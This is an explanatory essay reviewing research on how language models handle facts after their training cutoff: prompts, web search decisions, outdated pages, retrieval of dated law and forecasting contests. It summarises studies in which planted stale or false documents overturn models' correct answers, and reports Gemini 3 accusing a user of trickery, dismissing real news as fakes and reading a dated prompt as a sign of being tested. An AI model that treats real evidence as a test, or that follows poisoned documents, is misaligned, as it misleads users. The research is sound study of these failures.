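Prompts can change how a model's forecasts appear to weigh history, but they don't reliably remove what the model learned in training. This counts against a strict comparison with human cohorts, because a person who started work in 2005 can't gain a 1970s career by reading a paragraph, whereas the same model weights produced forecasts for both economists. In the reversion formula, the prompts seem to change the long-run rate μ and the persistence φ while the latest inflation rate stays the same, so a model's training era evidently doesn't limit it to one value of either.

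Like models, people who know how an event turned out find it hard to set that knowledge aside and judge what they would have predicted, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. And human cohorts don't differ mainly in what they know. The central bankers in Malmendier's research all knew about the 1970s, but what they had lived through still helped predict their votes. A prompt that changes how much weight a model gives the 1970s, without removing any knowledge, is therefore closer to the human effect than one that erased the later years would be.

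Role-play is also weak evidence of a model's default outlook. A young economist could write a convincing forecast in the voice of a veteran and still expect 2% inflation. The neutral prompt matters most for studying the effect of a training era, because it shows what a model forecasts without an assigned past. Stevanović used that prompt with only two models, both trained on text about the inflation of 2021. A better test would give all three prompts to models with different cutoffs, along with figures from after all their cutoffs. If the experienced and young forecasts stayed about the same across models but the neutral forecast moved with the cutoff, the training era would probably be affecting the default, even though a prompt could override it.

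## Whether search results override older beliefs

Unlike a stated date or an assigned role, a web search can give a model facts from after its training cutoff. If a borrower asks whether 5% is a high mortgage rate, a model trained almost entirely on text from years when rates were 3% could search and base its answer on this week's rate of 7%.

To give the borrower a current answer, the model first has to recognize that the question depends on the date and decide to search. It has to look for rates in the actual current year, which may differ from the year it assumes. The search has to return a current page, although older pages may match the question just as well. Then the model has to accept a figure more than twice as high as the one it learned. A failure at any step gives the borrower an outdated answer, but the model rejects current evidence only if it fails at the last one.

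### Deciding whether to search

On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, answered that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that reports of his capture probably came from misinformation. Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly.

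Wired attributed the errors to training cutoffs, and the version of ChatGPT it used had a cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). The Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff alone can't explain the earlier wrong answer. The Tow Center blames the software that decides which questions need a search. Searching uses computing power and slows the reply, so chatbots don't do it every time, and the companies don't disclose how the chatbots decide when to search. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which may have led it to spend less effort on the answer.

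The second test is good evidence that the cutoff wasn't the whole problem, but it can't show what the rest of the problem was. Marcus got a correct answer from ChatGPT only a couple of hours after Wired's test and suspects that OpenAI had already patched the problem. There was also much more coverage to find by January 5. Perplexity's "late 2025" suggests that it may have used sources only weeks old, in which case its error came from outdated pages. To show that ChatGPT decides inconsistently, someone would have had to ask it many times in the first few hours.

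A model that searches only when it detects a gap in its knowledge must be able to detect where its knowledge ends. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compared the accuracy of models with how often they claimed to know the answer. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it kept claiming to know the answers until the first quarter of 2023. Two Qwen models were near chance throughout and claimed to know the answers until 2024. Pęzik and colleagues found that some models are much better at declining questions about events after their knowledge ended. The smallest Gemma 3 model they tested declined only 13% of these questions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99%. They attribute the range to differences in post-training.

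The German law test by Prior and colleagues may show this effect in practice. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 could decide when to search the web. On laws that had changed after the cutoff, searching raised GPT-5.1's share of correct outcomes only from 40% to 47%, but raised Claude's from 24% to 63%. Without search, Claude, though the older model, had declined 22 of the 115 questions for lack of information, while GPT-5.1 had declined none. GPT-5.1 may often have treated searching as unnecessary, but the published scores don't include how often either model searched.

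### Wrong years and outdated pages

Google's suggested instructions for Gemini 3 Flash, in a copy published by Tabbit, also tell the model that it "MUST follow the provided current time" when it writes search queries. Google probably included this because the model sometimes searched for the wrong year. This use of the date differs from the date lines in system prompts discussed earlier because the year in a query affects which documents the model sees.

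*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses 144 questions about fast-changing facts to measure how often searches go wrong. When a model answered incorrectly, software checked whether its search had returned the necessary evidence and, if not, whether the query caused the failure. The software then asked the model again with only the correct documents and, if it answered correctly, once more with the other search results added.

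For GPT-5.4, 27.8% of the failures involved a bad query or a search that missed the evidence, while 88.9% involved a wrong answer even with the right documents available. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 23.1% and 100%. (A failure can count towards both.) The percentages imply samples of only about 18 and 26 failures, so they are rough. Still, the main difficulty for both models was usually conflicting information on other pages rather than finding the right page.

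The quality of the search tool matters too. GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% of the questions correctly without searching and 70.1% with OpenAI's own search. With two outside search tools it scored 41.0% and 36.1%, both lower than its score without searching.

A search can also return a page that is too new. Prior and colleagues wrote 197 further questions in which an older version of the law applies. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty, which was unlawful until the law changed in August 2017. With web search, models scored 20 to 24 points higher on cases from after October 2014 than on earlier ones, probably because search engines favour the current text of a law. No other method produced a significant difference.

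To address this, Prior and colleagues built two systems that give the model only the law in force on the relevant date. One retrieves the provisions closest in meaning to the question. The other has the model choose provisions from the statute's table of contents. The results table gives the share of correct outcomes, excluding questions that combine several older provisions.

| Law that applies | Model | No documents | Web search | Date filter, closest meaning | Date filter, table of contents |
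|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed after the cutoff | GPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% | 83% |
| Changed after the cutoff | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 87% | 83% |
| Older version | GPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| Older version | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79% | 81% |
| Older version | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 50% | 44% |

The two systems performed about equally well, and removing the date filter substantially reduced accuracy on the questions used to check it. The filter seems to matter more than how the system chooses among the remaining provisions. But the filter depends on a database that records when each version of a law was in force, and nobody keeps such a record for articles about whether a mortgage rate is high.

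If outdated documents aren't filtered out, they can make a model answer incorrectly when it would otherwise have been right. For *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 rules and recommendations that official sources later reversed, in medicine, law, software and online platform policy. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly without documents. In one experiment, without any instruction to trust it, a single outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. Telling the models to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. In a stress test of GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

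For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues also showed models the same old document twice, asking them to answer once as of a date when it still applied and once as of a date when it no longer did. The dates alone changed the answers only slightly. When the prompt also stated when the document had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases and the largest Llama model in at least 47. Large models can evidently use an expiry date, but they seldom work out on their own that a document has expired.

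### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

The best-known case of a model rejecting current evidence comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, who tried Gemini 3 the day before its release. According to BusinessGhana, he told the model that the date was November 17, 2025, and it accused him of trying to trick it. When he showed it news articles, images and search results, it dismissed them as AI-generated fakes and listed what it called "dead giveaways". Karpathy realized that he had not turned on its search tool. Once he did, the model found the same news, accepted the date and apologized.

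Some suspicion was reasonable, since a user can upload fake articles and the model had no way to check them. But it should have been less confident that the year was still 2024, because there is usually a gap between a model's cutoff and its use. The model rejected the evidence Karpathy supplied but accepted much the same evidence from its own search, so the source of a document may matter as much as its content.

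Search results didn't always end a model's disbelief. Asked in February 2026 who led the American Department of War, Gemini 3 Pro correctly named Pete Hegseth, but one user's excerpts from its reasoning show that it treated the 2026 news reports as signs of an "alternate reality or satire". It also called GPT-5.2, a real model, speculative, and took the date in its prompt as a hint that someone was testing it. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the model editing a newsletter about recent events in AI as though it were fiction, partly because the system prompt gave a date in November 2025.

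These are anecdotes, and people share the strangest examples. The February user also found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer. The disbelief is therefore less harmful for questions of simple fact, but perhaps more harmful for questions that require judgment. If a model treats a 7% mortgage rate as part of a fictional scenario, it can repeat the figure correctly and still advise the borrower as if real rates were 3%.

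Results from a later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, are somewhat reassuring. It has the same stated cutoff as Gemini 3 Pro, January 2025, and searching raised its score on the test by Hu and colleagues from 34.0% to 64.6%, the largest gain among thirteen models. At least 112 of the 144 questions concern 2025 or 2026, so the model couldn't have improved that much if it rejected most news from after its cutoff. The test doesn't measure whether the model still treats the news as hypothetical without saying so.

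### How easily a document overrides memory

Controlled experiments can skip the search by giving the model a document directly. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions, many of them about films and books, and put a false statement before each one, such as the wrong director for a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

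The models resisted the false answer more if they had already given their own answer earlier in the conversation. In that case, Claude switched to the false answer 85% of the time, GPT-5.5 84%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 73% and DeepSeek V3 53%. Gemini's rate hardly changed, at 96%. How well known the subject was also mattered. Claude switched on 95% of the questions about obscure subjects and 72% of those about popular ones. A chatbot that answers from memory and searches only after the user objects may therefore be harder to correct than one that searches first.

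The instructions mattered most. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, they almost always followed it. When he told them to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, the three commercial models followed the document only 6% to 12% of the time, compared with 51% for Llama and 71% for DeepSeek. Google recommends that developers explicitly tell Gemini 3 that the supplied text is the only source of truth when the model must work with information that conflicts with its training.

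The override rates overstate how much knowledge the models gave up, because without a document they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly and so had little knowledge to override on the rest. However, when the prompt reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, it adopted the false answer 98% of the time, whether its earlier answer had been right or wrong.

Earlier studies reached conflicting results. According to Jeripity Venkata, Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that they followed a contradicting document about 96% of the time. Longpre's team had swapped names in existing passages, which left details that didn't fit the new names, whereas Xie's team used fluent new passages. Jeripity Venkata thinks this explains the difference but didn't test it. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in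 RAG Systems* (2026) also cites work in which large models sometimes rejected outside evidence, so high override rates aren't universal.

The models in the study by Ahmed and colleagues followed true, current documents in 97% to 100% of trials. Their pretraining data contained many passages that supported the older rule, yet one short document was enough to override it. This is strong evidence against the idea that facts from the training era are hard to override. But the same models often followed outdated documents too, so they seem to rely on the document in the prompt without necessarily identifying which information is current.

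Real searches return several documents, which may disagree. In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues gave the smaller GPT-5.4-mini a fixed set of pages for each question. With only the correct pages, it scored 70.8%. Adding outdated pages lowered the score to 64.6%. This effect was much smaller than in the study by Ahmed and colleagues, probably because the current page was also present. Adding pages that answered a slightly different question, often newer than the correct page, lowered the score to 55.6%. It fell to 34.0% when the set also included republished old claims and invented ones, and the web addresses were hidden.

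The models judged pages largely by their dates and web addresses. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated pages, without changing the text, lowered scores by 7.3 points, and swapping the web addresses of genuine and false pages lowered them by 23.6. An outdated page with a recent date can therefore mislead a model more than one with its true date. Asking a model to check each page for relevance and reliability before answering helped in some of the hardest cases, but no method restored scores to the level the models reached with only correct pages.

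In all of these tests, the answer is a fact that appears in some document. Reasoning from a fact that contradicts what the model has learned is harder. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models could draw conclusions from a premise in the prompt. They were right 60% to 75% of the time when the premise added something new, but close to 50% of the time, about the same as guessing, when it contradicted what they had learned. Tuning helped only a little with contradictory premises. Newer models may do better, and none of the contradictions involved dates.

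A search result can make a model state the current mortgage rate, much as price data raised GPT-3.5's estimate of British inflation. But the override rates don't show whether the model would then use that figure to conclude that a 5% mortgage is cheap.

### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests test that kind of reasoning, because no document contains the answer. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared teams of the ten best bots and ten professional forecasters on Metaculus questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring of 2026, but a year before that it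 was 20 points.

Rankings like these don't show what each system had read before it made a forecast. Forecasting systems commonly search the web for every question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes one that does. When it is tested on past events, a second model reads each search result and removes anything that describes events after the date chosen for the forecast, because websites often update an article without changing its publication date. A live contest doesn't need this filter because the outcome hasn't happened yet, so a system can use everything published before it answers.

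If the winning systems worked this way, the results are good evidence that current information can largely make up for an old cutoff. A bot that kept assuming the conditions of its training era still held would struggle to match professionals who read the news every day. Access to news probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since chatbots could already search the web in 2025. The models have also become better at using what they find. Running the same bots on the same questions with search turned off would show how much each change contributed.

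A system could win the contest and still lean slightly towards its training era. Many of the questions are about specific events, such as whether a government will pass a law by a certain date, and an outdated idea of normal inflation has little influence on the answers. The contest scores also average over many subjects, so errors on the few questions that depend on such an idea might not be visible. The best bots are also carefully built, and may search more thoroughly than a chatbot does when someone asks it about a mortgage.

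### Searching or retraining

Developers could also keep a model current by retraining it more often. Retraining costs the same however many people use the model, while searching adds a cost to each question. In the test by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 cost about 4 cents per question without search and 8 cents with it, because it read roughly 41,000 tokens of search results and other text per question. Gemini 3.1 Pro read about five times as much, and its cost rose from 3 cents to 49. These figures exclude search fees.

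The number of questions at which retraining would become cheaper is

cost of retraining / extra cost of searching per question

If an update cost $10 million (an invented figure) and each search added 4 cents, 250 million searches would cost as much as the update. A popular chatbot might reach that number fairly soon. But the comparison only makes sense for questions that an update could answer. A search could give ChatGPT the news of Maduro's capture within hours, which no training schedule could have done.

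Training data seems to be getting fresher. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that cutoffs have moved closer to release dates. But a newer model doesn't necessarily have a later cutoff, since Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 share a cutoff of June 2026. Even when an update adds newer facts, the model may not use them. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined cases in which four models gave an outdated answer although their weights also held the newer one. Putting a date at the start of the prompt recovered the newer fact in 61% to 81% of those cases.

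Retraining can fix some problems that search can't, because it updates the model before anyone asks a question. A model trained on news of the latest rise in mortgage rates is more likely to check an old figure and to use the right search terms. The two remedies also work well together. A talk summarized in Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash passed more than 70% of a set of programming tests without help, partly because of its newer cutoff, but needed up-to-date instructions in its prompt to reach 90%. The speaker warned that these instructions also go out of date, and that nothing alerts the developer when this happens.

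Neither retraining nor search is certain to correct an anchored prior, such as a model's idea of a normal mortgage rate. Retraining adds only a few months of text to the decades of text that shaped that idea. A search can find a table of mortgage rates since the 1970s, and the model could judge 5% against it. But a question like "Is a 5% mortgage rate high?" may prompt the model to look up only today's rate.
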